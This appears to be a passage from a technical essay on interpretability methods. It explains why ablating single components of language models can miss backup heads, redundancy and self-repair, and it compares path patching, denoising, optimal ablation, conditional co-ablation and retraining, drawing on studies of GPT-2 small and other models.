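The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not that such models are common. It also covers only activations, gradients and the effects of single ablations, so a researcher who examined the weights could see that b is connected to the logits and n isn't.

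Real backups also tend to be partly detectable in the intact model. Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores separated GPT-2 small's eight documented backup heads from the other heads outside the primary group. They measured the chance that a score would rank a random backup above a random non-backup, so guessing would give 0.5. Single ablation reached 0.60, and the best other score they took from the intact model reached 0.67. A researcher who relied on these scores would have missed most of the backups.

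### Are real networks like this?

The toy models use values chosen so that removing a component leaves the output exactly the same. In real networks, effects come in degrees, and several causes of the same behaviour often add up. If the output were a + b, with a = 1 and b = 1.5, removing either component would lower it noticeably. Mueller accepts that networks often work this way, and granted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

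But causes can be redundant even when their effects come in degrees. Mueller gives the example of a later neuron whose response levels off. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the input of a logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is 0.9997 with both neurons. Removing one lowers it only to 0.982, while removing both lowers it to 0.5.

Researchers also tend to turn graded results into a yes or no by keeping only components whose effects exceed some cutoff. This can hide a mechanism even when its components' effects are additive. If ten components each add 0.08 logits and the cutoff is 0.1, a search will discard all ten, although together they add 0.8 logits.

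There is some evidence of overdetermination in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues looked at places where several components feed into the same later one, and sorted them into three types of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and at an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. They distinguished the gates by comparing the connections that matter when removed from a normal run with those that matter when restored to a corrupted one.

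When Chen and colleagues removed a single connection from an OR gate, the model's output changed very little. They had classified connections as OR partly because removing them did little, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Stronger evidence comes from the IOI task, where the connections into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed into the same S-inhibition head. If any one of them is enough, ablating them one at a time would make them all look unnecessary.

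The same study also supports the objection. Chen and colleagues found that replacing a whole ADDER gate changed the output considerably more than replacing a whole AND or OR gate. So overdetermination seems to occur in GPT-2 small, but additive contributions account for more of the model's behaviour on these tasks.

In 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, wrote that overdetermination and preemption "seem likely to be frequent" because redundancy is so common in neural networks. This goes further than Mueller did in 2024, but it is an expectation rather than a measured frequency. Their own results on the IOI circuit, the best-known example of redundancy in a language model, are mixed. Three of the four backup heads that behave much like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were in place, so they mostly just add to the total. Other backup heads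 did respond, such as head 10.2, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed.

All of these tests for redundancy between particular heads used GPT-2 small, so they provide little evidence about how common overdetermination is in the much larger models now in use.

Mueller suggests that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the components that ablation misses are not a random sample, and researchers would systematically overlook certain kinds of mechanism. That would make the misses harder to accept, even for a practical method. No one has measured whether this happens.

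A better objection is Rushing and Nanda's point that a few components usually have most of the effect, so partial repair will rarely keep them from being detected. Suppose a researcher can detect any fall of at least 0.1 logits. A contribution of 2.0 logits would go undetected only if the network restored more than 95% of it. For a contribution of 0.5 logits, the network would have to restore more than 80%, and for 0.2 logits, more than 50%.

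If the network restores 70% of every contribution, a null result rules out any contribution above about 0.33 logits. That is often enough for a researcher who only wants to find the largest components. But using this bound requires knowing that repair is partial on the prompts in question, and the bound doesn't help with mechanisms that consist of many small contributions or with overdetermination. In the overdetermination model, *a* could be half of a very large mechanism, and removing it would have no effect even though nothing repairs the loss.

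### How weak is the evidence?

A null result is still some evidence against a mechanism, but how much depends on how often mechanisms have backups. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a researcher tests whether a network has a certain mechanism by ablating the component most likely to carry it. Suppose also that if the network lacks the mechanism, the chance of a null result is 0.95 rather than 1, because ablation sometimes does incidental damage. If the network has the mechanism but no backup, the chance is 0.05. If it has both the mechanism and a backup, meaning any redundancy that would hide the loss, the chance is 0.9.

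In a hypothetical set of 1,000 networks with the mechanism and 1,000 without it, 30% of the mechanisms have backups. Of the 700 networks with a mechanism and no backup, 35 give a null result. Of the 300 with a backup, 270 do. Of the 1,000 with no mechanism, 950 do. That makes 1,255 null results, 305 of them from networks with the mechanism. A researcher who started with even odds should therefore still think there is a 24% chance that the mechanism exists.

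| Share of mechanisms with a backup | Chance that the mechanism exists after a null result | Chance that it exists after a harmful ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 30% | 24% | 93% |
| 60% | 37% | 90% |

Backups greatly weaken the evidence from a null result but hardly affect the evidence from a harmful ablation. If no mechanisms have backups, the two results are equally informative. If 60% do, a harmful ablation still raises the probability that the mechanism exists from 50% to 90%, while a null result only lowers it from 50% to 37%. It can therefore be reasonable to trust ablation as evidence for a mechanism without trusting a null result as evidence against one.

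Measured repair rates can't replace the invented backup rates, because they describe how much of a lost contribution the network restores. A backup rate is the share of mechanisms that have a backup that would hide their removal. Nobody knows this share for language models in general, and it probably differs between tasks.

How likely the mechanism was before the ablation also matters. A mechanism that other evidence had made 90% likely would be 32% likely after a null result if backups never occurred, but 74% likely if 30% of mechanisms had them.

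Repeating the experiment adds little evidence, because a backup that hid the loss the first time will probably hide it again. Suppose the researcher ablates the same component on a new set of prompts and again sees no change. Of the 305 networks that have the mechanism but showed no change in the first test, 270 have a backup. Assuming that chance errors in the two tests are unrelated, the second null result therefore lowers the probability that the mechanism exists only from 24% to 21%. If we mistakenly treated the two results as independent, we would lower it to about 9%.

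## Which tests of a single component reveal what ablation hides?

Repeating an ablation adds little evidence, but a different experiment on the same component can add a lot. Researchers can stop later components from compensating, restore the component instead of removing it, or choose its replacement value more carefully. These tests still alter one component at a time, and none reveals everything that ablation hides.

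### Freezing the rest of the network

Researchers can measure a component's direct effect by preventing later components from compensating. They run the model normally and save every component's output. Then they rerun it on the same prompt, replacing one component's output and overwriting the outputs of all later components with the saved values. If they also freeze the normalisation scale, they recover the full 0.5 logits that the head in Rushing and Nanda's example contributes.

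In the preemption model, freezing b at 0 keeps it from taking over when we remove a, so the output falls to 0.

Path patching sends a component's altered output to only one chosen target, whereas ordinary ablation lets it reach every later component. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the name movers, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents it as a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour arises.

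Path patching can separate two arrangements of components A and B that Heimersheim and Nanda say look identical when a researcher patches whole components. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's output and boosts or cancels its signal. Copy suppression and erasure have the second structure, so path patching can measure what a component writes separately from how later components counteract it.

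Freezing doesn't reveal a dormant backup. In the preemption model, b is already 0 in the saved run, so removing it changes nothing, no matter what else we freeze. Freezing also doesn't help with overdetermination, because there is no response to prevent.

Researchers have to use path patching to test components that mainly supply information to others, such as the S-inhibition heads, by patching the path from them into the heads that use the information. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large parts of the network and using path patching last, to test how the important components interact.

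A frozen run also combines activations that no input would produce together. On the IOI task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress "Mary" because the name movers predict it. If we remove the name movers and freeze those two heads, they still suppress "Mary" even though the name movers no longer predict it. The result accurately measures the name movers' contribution, but not what the model would do without them.

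When everything downstream is frozen, no later component computes anything from a mixture of normal and altered inputs. Path patching into an intermediate component is riskier because that component has to process such a mixture. Rushing and Nanda still suggest path patching as a way to keep a model closer to its normal states than patching full components does.

### Restoring a component instead of removing it

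Researchers can also use denoising, which tests whether one component's output can restore an answer. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", called the corrupted prompt, but replaces one component's output with its output from a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Rome", that output was sufficient.

In noising, the researcher does the reverse, inserting an output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checking whether the model still answers "Rome". This is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen replacement prompt.

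The two can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and C produces the answer:

| | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | Answer lost | No effect |
| C needs only one of them (OR) | No effect | Answer restored |

The results for B are the same. Noising one of two redundant inputs doesn't reveal its role because the other is still enough. Denoising one of two jointly necessary inputs doesn't reveal its role either, because the other is still corrupted.

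Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary, whereas denoising identifies only the neuron.

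The neuron passes this test because its saved output already reflects the head's output. So when denoising a late component restores the answer, that doesn't show the component could have produced the answer without the earlier ones.

In a real model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising name mover 9.9 had about nine times the effect of noising it. Missing backups may not explain the whole difference. The corrupted prompts contained unrelated names, so the copy-suppression heads had no earlier "Mary" to attend to and probably couldn't suppress the inserted prediction. Denoising may therefore have overstated how much the head adds to the margin on a normal prompt.

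A null result from patching in either direction also depends on what the two prompts share. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that process who the leader is, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise trying several kinds of corrupted prompt.

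### Dormant components

Denoising finds the active component, a, in the preemption model but not the dormant one, b. In that model, b is ReLU(u − a) and the output is a + b. The corrupted input is u = 0, which makes a, b and the output all 0. If we insert a's normal value of 1, b stays at ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 and the output rises to 1. Inserting b's normal value changes nothing, because b is 0 in both the normal and corrupted runs.

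Mueller proposes a broader test that covers this case. Researchers would ablate active components and inject high activations into inactive ones. A component would count as a cause if either intervention had the expected effect. Setting b to 1 in the corrupted run raises the output to 1, so b would count as a cause.

The table shows how much each test changes the output of the toy models. In the cancellation model, a later component subtracts exactly what component a adds. The corrupted run sets every component to 0.

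| Test | Overdetermination: a | Preemption: a | Preemption: b | Cancellation: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation with other components frozen | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Denoising | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Injecting a value of 1 into the corrupted run | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Injection looks like the best test here, but only because we know that 1 is the right value to inject. A researcher can raise a neuron's single activation, but an attention head writes a whole vector, and most large vectors would be meaningless. For a head, a researcher could inject its output from a different kind of prompt where it is active, since several of the backup name movers copy names in other text.

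Injection also shows only that a component can produce the behaviour. A neuron whose output happens to favour "Mary" would pass this test if we raised its activation far enough, even if it never took part in the IOI task, whether the name movers are intact or ablated. Mueller recommends the method but doesn't test it on a language model.

### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues used noising and denoising to sort GPT-2 small's connections into three types of gate. They assign a connection to an AND gate if it matters only under noising, an OR gate if it matters only under denoising, and an ADDER gate if it matters under both.

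They modified the three circuit-finding methods from their toy-model experiment to work in both directions, and tested them on IOI and two other tasks. In one, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. In the other, it has to follow "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself".

The labels depend on how many connections each test can select. If the noising set is much larger than the denoising set, some additive connections will appear only in the larger set and be mislabeled as AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore made the two sets the same size. This is a practical assumption, since a network may not have equal numbers of AND and OR connections.

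To check the labels, they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, repeating this 30 times for each receiving component. For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one, because losing one already disables the gate. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect.

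This agrees with the theory, but it isn't a fully independent test, because Chen and colleagues had also used the difference between removing one connection and removing two to choose the sizes of the two sets.

The combined method improved completeness. Chen and colleagues measured this by removing the whole circuit from the model and seeing how badly the rest performed, which is a simpler test than Wang and colleagues' comparison of damaged circuits with damaged models. Removing a circuit found by the combined method did more damage than removing one of equal size found by noising alone, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. The improvement was greatest for the gradient-based method, which misses OR connections entirely under noising.

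The combined approach also produced more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits differed. With the method that learns which connections to keep, IOI circuits of 1,000 connections differed on about 90 more connections under noising alone than under the combined approach.

Faithfulness is how well a circuit does the task alone. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising, and both were more faithful than those from denoising. The exception was again the gradient-based method, for which the combination improved faithfulness considerably. Chen and colleagues concede that without a general gain in faithfulness, it is hard to show that their circuits are better.

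But we should expect this if the extra connections are redundant, since they make the explanation more complete without making the circuit work better.

The combined method still has no category for preemption. In the preemption model, component a matters only under denoising, so the method would label it OR, although it has no active partner. The dormant component b matters under neither test, so the method would leave it out. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but this works only when the backup is already active in the normal run. Some of GPT-2 small's backup heads are partly active, which should make them easier to find than b.

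### Choosing the replacement value

Li and Janson use "spoofing" to mean the harm an ablation does by inserting wrong information, rather than by deleting information that later components need. A replacement value might make the model treat the prompt like a different one, or conflict with the other components so badly that later activations stop making sense.

Their solution is optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

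a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, intact model)

Here L measures how far the two models' predictions differ, and the average is over prompts for the task. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the component's mean output and adjusting it by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less harm on average than the best constant. This includes the replacements used in zero, mean and resample ablation. The proof is that a randomly drawn replacement does the average of the harm its possible values would do as constants, and none of those constants can do less harm than the best one.

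The choice of ablation method makes a large difference on the IOI task. For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did only 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the harm the usual methods measured for a typical component came from spoofing rather than from the loss of the component's information.

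Optimal ablation therefore makes a finding of harm more trustworthy, but it can't show that a component matters when zeroing it does no harm. The best constant never does more harm than zero, so a component hidden by a backup stays hidden. If a component writes the same output on every test prompt, the best constant is that output, and optimal ablation would show no effect however much the model relied on the component.

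Researchers can also hold the normalisation scale at its value from the unablated run while letting later heads and MLPs respond. Rushing and Nanda recommend either doing this or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream more than other kinds of ablation do. Neither precaution stops later components from compensating.

A 2026 experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B shows how easily the replacement value can change a conclusion. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, most of them inactive on any given input. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The researcher then ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time, using 2,000 token sequences that contained a repetition:

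| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 seemed to be the main source of the feature under zero ablation, but no head seemed to drive it under mean ablation. The researcher's explanation is that heads never output exactly zero in training, so zeroing one can have unpredictable effects.

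This may well be right, but mean ablation could also have hidden a real contribution. The researcher averaged each head's output over the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3's output marks a repetition in much the same way every time, the average still carries that signal. Backup heads could also explain the null result, as the researcher acknowledges. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt the first result, but doesn't show that head 3 is irrelevant.

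### When an effect comes from a dormant pathway

A positive result can mislead too, because a patch may produce its effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen even when every inserted value occurs naturally. Suppose the activations of two neurons always fall within a circle of radius 1, and one run gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first run with the second neuron's value from the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single coordinates will eventually produce such combinations unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes.

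Many unnatural combinations are harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues construct a small example in which the difference matters. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B, each represented by four numbers:

Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0)

Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1)

One of the network's hidden units computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), where h1 to h4 are the four numbers. The unit outputs 0 on all four natural inputs. The network chooses A if the sum of its hidden units' outputs is above 0.

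Researchers often test whether a direction represents the class by adding the average difference between A and B, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B input. For (0, 0, 1, 0) this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the other units stay at 0. The network switches to A, as the researcher predicted, but entirely because of a unit that no natural input activates.

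*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related problem with patching along a single direction in an MLP's activations. The direction can combine two parts, one that varies between prompts but doesn't affect the output, and another that could affect the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along the direction uses the variation in the first part to activate the second, even though patching along either part alone would do almost nothing.

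Grant and colleagues define a hidden pathway as one that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. A completely dormant backup fits this definition. Such a pathway can hide the primary component's real contribution when a researcher ablates it, or make a component appear to contribute when a researcher patches in a new value. Freezing everything downstream avoids both problems because no later component can respond, but it also reveals nothing about the backup.

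*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how easily interventions activate such pathways by planting them in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. Switching the pathways off then showed which interventions had depended on them.

Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially vulnerable. One such method, distributed alignment search, learns which direction to swap between two prompts so that the answer changes. For the three types of planted pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of the method's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" came mainly through the planted pathways. Checking how far the patched activations were from natural ones didn't help, because on this task successes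 through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

These results show what can happen when a hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how often one exists. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception came when Liu and Chen kept the search in Qwen2.5-7B away from the direction it would normally have used. On a subject-verb agreement task, 49 of the 154 successful interventions then depended heavily on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows which mechanism the unmodified model uses.

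The low figure for standard interventions is reassuring only about hidden pathways that involve individual neurons leaving their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of the misleading successes in those cases, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

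## What do removing several components and retraining reveal?

In the overdetermination model, the output falls only when we remove both components. Researchers can look for this redundancy with joint ablation, which removes several components in the same run, but they must choose which ones.

### Too many sets to test

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples and about 481 million sets of five. Gong and colleagues took 2.9 seconds to ablate all 144 heads one at a time on 48 prompts. At that speed, testing every pair would take three and a half minutes, every triple just under three hours, and every set of five 112 days. The IOI circuit has eleven name movers and backup heads in total, and testing every set of eleven heads in the model would take about six million years.

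Larger models reach this limit sooner. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and ablating them one at a time took three minutes in total. Ablating every pair would take about a day and every triple about a year, even without including MLP neurons.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, avoids most of this work by starting from components that the researcher already knows to be important, called the primary set. It then looks for components that become more important once the primary set is gone. On the IOI task, with the three name movers as the primary set, it works like this:

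1. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and measure how much the model's output changes.
2. Ablate the three name movers together and take the result as a new baseline.
3. With the name movers still missing, ablate each of the 141 heads again and measure how much the output changes from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the first measurement for each head from the second, and rank the heads by the difference.

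The score is therefore:

score = size of the head's effect without the primary set − size of its effect with the primary set

A head scores near zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions, because its effect barely changes. A dormant backup scores high because its effect is small at first and larger later. The procedure takes 283 ablated runs.

The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer, because the method uses the changes in the logits of all 50,257 tokens. Gong and colleagues define the size of an effect as the variance of these changes, weighting each token by its probability in the normal run. Variance doesn't depend on the direction of the changes, so a head that works against the right answer can score as highly as one that supports it.

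### Interaction terms

The growth in a component's effect has an exact meaning. Let effect(u) be the change in the output when we remove component u alone. The interaction between u and another component s is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

interaction(u, s) = effect(u and s) − effect(u) − effect(s)

If we remove s first, the further effect of removing u is:

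effect(u and s) − effect(s) = effect(u) + interaction(u, s)

So removing s changes the effect of u by exactly their interaction. In the overdetermination model, removing a or b alone has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 1. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so removing a raises the effect of b from 0 to 1.

With two primary components, s and t, the change in u's effect is a sum of three terms:

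interaction(u, s) + interaction(u, t) + interaction(u, s, t)

The last term is the joint effect of removing all three components, minus their separate effects and every pairwise interaction. It matters when any one of the three is enough to produce the full output. Removing one or two of them then leaves the output unchanged, so every pairwise interaction is 0 and a researcher who tested every pair would find no effect. Removing all three lowers the output by 1, so the three-way interaction is 1. If the researcher takes two of them as the primary set, the effect of removing the third grows from 0 to 1 once that set is removed.

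Gong and colleagues prove that the same holds for a primary set of any size. The method takes little compute because it measures the total without computing each term. But positive and negative interactions can cancel in the total, and the total doesn't show which primary component a backup replaces.

### How well the method finds backups

Conditional co-ablation achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.941 at ranking GPT-2 small's eight documented backup heads above other heads, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. Using only the effects measured after the removal gave 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from comparing effects before and after the removal.

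A ranking that scores 0.941 still contains many errors when only eight of 141 heads are documented backups. The top eight heads included four of the documented backups, and the top twenty included six. Some of the other high-ranking heads may also be backups, since the documented list is probably incomplete.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the right size would make the same heads stand out. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin, and size of the change to the output. With these as the primary set, the method scored about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads the researcher removes first, not just on how much damage their removal does.

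This also means that the researcher needs a good primary set. A single name mover is enough, but adding heads from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowers the score, to 0.92 with one such head and 0.74 with four. Conditional co-ablation can't find the primary set. If two components are fully redundant, ordinary ablation won't find it either, so the researcher would need another method, such as direct effects or denoising.

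A researcher who already knows the primary set might not need to remove anything to find the backups. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers' output in normal runs, and this ranking scored 0.93. This is consistent with their proof that a backup can look like an irrelevant component, because the proof covers only measurements of one component at a time. But the ranking favours late layers, and all eight backups are in the last three. Among heads in those three layers, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.91 for conditional co-ablation.

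Gong and colleagues then tested whether the heads they found make the circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from the whole model and from a circuit running alone, and measured incompleteness as the difference between the two drops in the margin. Incompleteness was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads raised it to 0.50. It was 0.30 for the published circuit, which includes backups.

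A low score here doesn't prove that the added heads are backups. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal lowered the score to 0.18, but only one of them was a documented backup. The score also covers a single removal, whereas Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers every set of components in the circuit.

No other model has documented backups, so Gong and colleagues ran a less direct test on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set and removed them along with ten more heads, chosen either by conditional co-ablation or at random. On sequences of repeated random tokens, the total damage was between 1.9 and 22 times as large when the ten heads were chosen by conditional co-ablation as when they were chosen at random.

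That is good evidence that the method picks relevant heads in other models, but weak evidence that they are backups, because heads that had been important all along would also do well on this test. A gradient-based ranking from the intact models did about as well, with an average ratio of 6.9 across model families, compared with 6.7 for conditional co-ablation.

### When no single head is enough

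A group of heads can matter far more than any of its members even if none of them is a backup. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They showed each model a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour that object usually is. They used only the examples where the model correctly answered both this question and one about the object's colour in the picture.

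By patching activations between the two questions, they found between 8 and 24 heads in each model that helped it choose between memory and the picture. They then zeroed these heads, singly and all together, and counted how often the answer switched from the remembered colour to the one in the picture:

| Model | Heads in the group | Answers flipped by the strongest single head | Answers flipped by the whole group |
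|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 41.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 9.4% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 26.2% | 75.0% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 58.7% | 95.9% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 18.1% | 88.7% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that the whole group of heads flipped could not be flipped by any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the amount of redundancy depends on the architecture. It may also depend on size, because in both families that the table lists at two sizes, the strongest single head flips far fewer answers in the larger model.

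These figures don't show that the heads compensate for one another. Removing one head lowered the remembered colour's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits even when the answer didn't flip. Suppose the margin is 3 and each of 21 heads contributes 0.2. Removing one head leaves a margin of 2.8 and the same answer, while removing all 21 leaves −1.2 and flips the answer. A researcher who removed the heads one at a time and counted only flipped answers would get 21 null results, although every head contributed and none compensated for another.

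### When joint ablation damages too much

The more components a researcher removes, the less they can learn from a fall in performance, because removing enough of a network damages its performance on any task. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small together with eight other heads. Accuracy on the IOI task was 71% when those eight were the documented backups, and 18% when they were the eight heads ranked highest by a gradient-based method on the intact model, none of which was a documented backup. A researcher who looked for the backups by maximising damage would therefore have chosen the wrong heads.

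Testing the same ablation on another task can show whether it caused general damage. When Lietzow and colleagues removed the same groups of heads and asked their models for the colour in the picture, only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers flipped. The models could evidently still read the image and name a colour, so general damage does not explain the loss.

Another check is to remove a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used both checks on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. For each prompt they listed the top 10% of heads and MLP layers by estimated importance, and they defined a task's circuit as the components on at least half of these lists. They then drew a random set from the rest of the model with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP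 layers, and calculated:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

For example, suppose accuracy is normally 90%, but falls to 70% without the random set and 25% without the circuit. Necessity is then (70 − 25) / 90 = 50%. The formula leaves out the first 20 points of the drop as the effect of removing that many components of any kind.

The circuits for most tasks passed this test, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing a different task's circuit. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy on a task fell after they removed its own circuit, then subtracted the average fall after they removed the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating importance and 5.4 with another.

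The circuits were so alike because they shared many components, mostly MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits under the first method, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Comparison with a matched random set can't reveal this problem, because removing components that the model needs for everything will do more damage than removing a random set, even if those components aren't specific to the task.

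Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the important neurons changed from prompt to prompt. A task's circuit typically contained only about 4% of the neurons that were important on any one prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP layers. So ablating a fixed list of neurons may leave most of the relevant ones in place and produce a null result even without self-repair.

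A component can fail the specificity test and still be part of the mechanism. For example, a model might need the same MLP layer for both addition and IOI. Li and Subramani suggest that models may generalise by reusing components in this way. The test can only show whether the damage is specific to one task.

### Removals that cancel out

Researchers also use joint ablation to check a finished circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) mean-ablates everything outside the circuit to test faithfulness, and the circuit itself to test completeness. Scores run from 0 (everything ablated) to 1 (the intact model), and a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The completeness test can reveal a backup even if researchers don't know where it is, because a backup outside the circuit would preserve the behaviour.

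The faithfulness test is easier to pass with an incomplete circuit. Suppose a proposed circuit adds 1 to the output, and two components outside it add 3 and −3. The output is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, and it is still 1 after ablating both outside components, so the circuit looks perfect. But ablating only the first gives −2, and ablating only the second gives 4, so both affect the output. An automatic search for circuits can remove components whose effects cancel like this, and produce a small circuit that seems to explain everything.

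One proposed solution is adversarial ablation. The researcher decides which components belong to the circuit, and an optimisation procedure (the adversary) then searches the remaining components for the subset whose removal damages the behaviour most. The circuit passes only if the behaviour survives this removal. In the example, the adversary could remove just the component that adds 3, and the circuit would fail.

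A strong enough adversary can also break a correct circuit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that unused parts of a network still produce some random interference, which an adversary can exploit. If 1,000 irrelevant components each contribute either 0.01 or −0.01, in equal numbers, their contributions cancel, but removing only the 500 positive ones lowers the output by 5. Researchers can limit this by making the adversary remove the same components on every prompt in a batch, so that it can't exploit accidents of a single prompt. How much robustness to demand is an open question. The paper suggests that some failures may be acceptable if researchers are unlikely to perform the ablations that cause them.

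Adversarial ablation solves the problem of cancellation but not redundancy. If the proposed circuit contains component a from the overdetermination model but not b, the adversary can remove b without changing the output, so the circuit passes even though it omits half of the mechanism. The completeness test would detect the omission, because b would still produce the output after the researcher removed a.

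### Retraining without the component

Researchers can train a new network without a component instead of removing the component from a trained network. This tests whether a network of that design could learn to work without the component, but not whether the original network uses it.

The two methods can give very different results. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared them in convolutional networks, where each layer combines information from nearby positions and deeper stacks can reach further along a sequence. The networks had to label each position on a simulated chromosome by which of two populations it came from. Tian removed all the blocks of layers that extended the network's reach together, because when any one block was removed alone, the others compensated and its importance seemed close to zero.

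Removing these blocks from trained networks lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, while training new networks without them lowered it by only 4.2, an eightfold difference. With real human genetic data, the drops were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a sixteenfold difference.

The main reason was that these networks normalised their activations using averages over the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of the entire input. Neighbouring positions usually had the same label, so this summary was nearly enough to solve the task. Each block contained its own normalisation layers, so ablating the blocks also removed part of the summary that the trained network relied on. A network trained without the blocks got the same information from its remaining normalisation layers.

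To confirm this, Tian changed only the normalisation. At one level of difficulty, when the network normalised with averages over the whole sequence, ablating the blocks lowered performance by 41.0 points, while training a new network without them lowered it by 4.5. When the network normalised each position separately, the drops were 43.7 and 37.4 points. Without the summary that whole-sequence averages provide, a new network depended on the blocks almost as much as the trained one did.

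The tenfold difference probably doesn't carry over to language models. Transformers usually normalise each token separately, and their attention heads can already reach the whole input. When Tian tried both kinds of normalisation in a transformer, accuracy differed by at most 0.25 points.

Tian says ablation overstates what the blocks contribute, which is fair if the question is whether a designer should include them. But the trained networks did depend on the blocks and their normalisation layers, since removing both lost 35 points. Tian also accepts that ablation and retraining "answer different questions".

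Unchanged performance after retraining is even weaker evidence about the original network than a null result from ablation, because retraining can build a replacement from scratch, while self-repair can use only what the trained network already contains. If someone trained GPT-2 small without heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, other heads would probably learn to copy names instead, so the new model's success would not be evidence about what those three heads do in the original.

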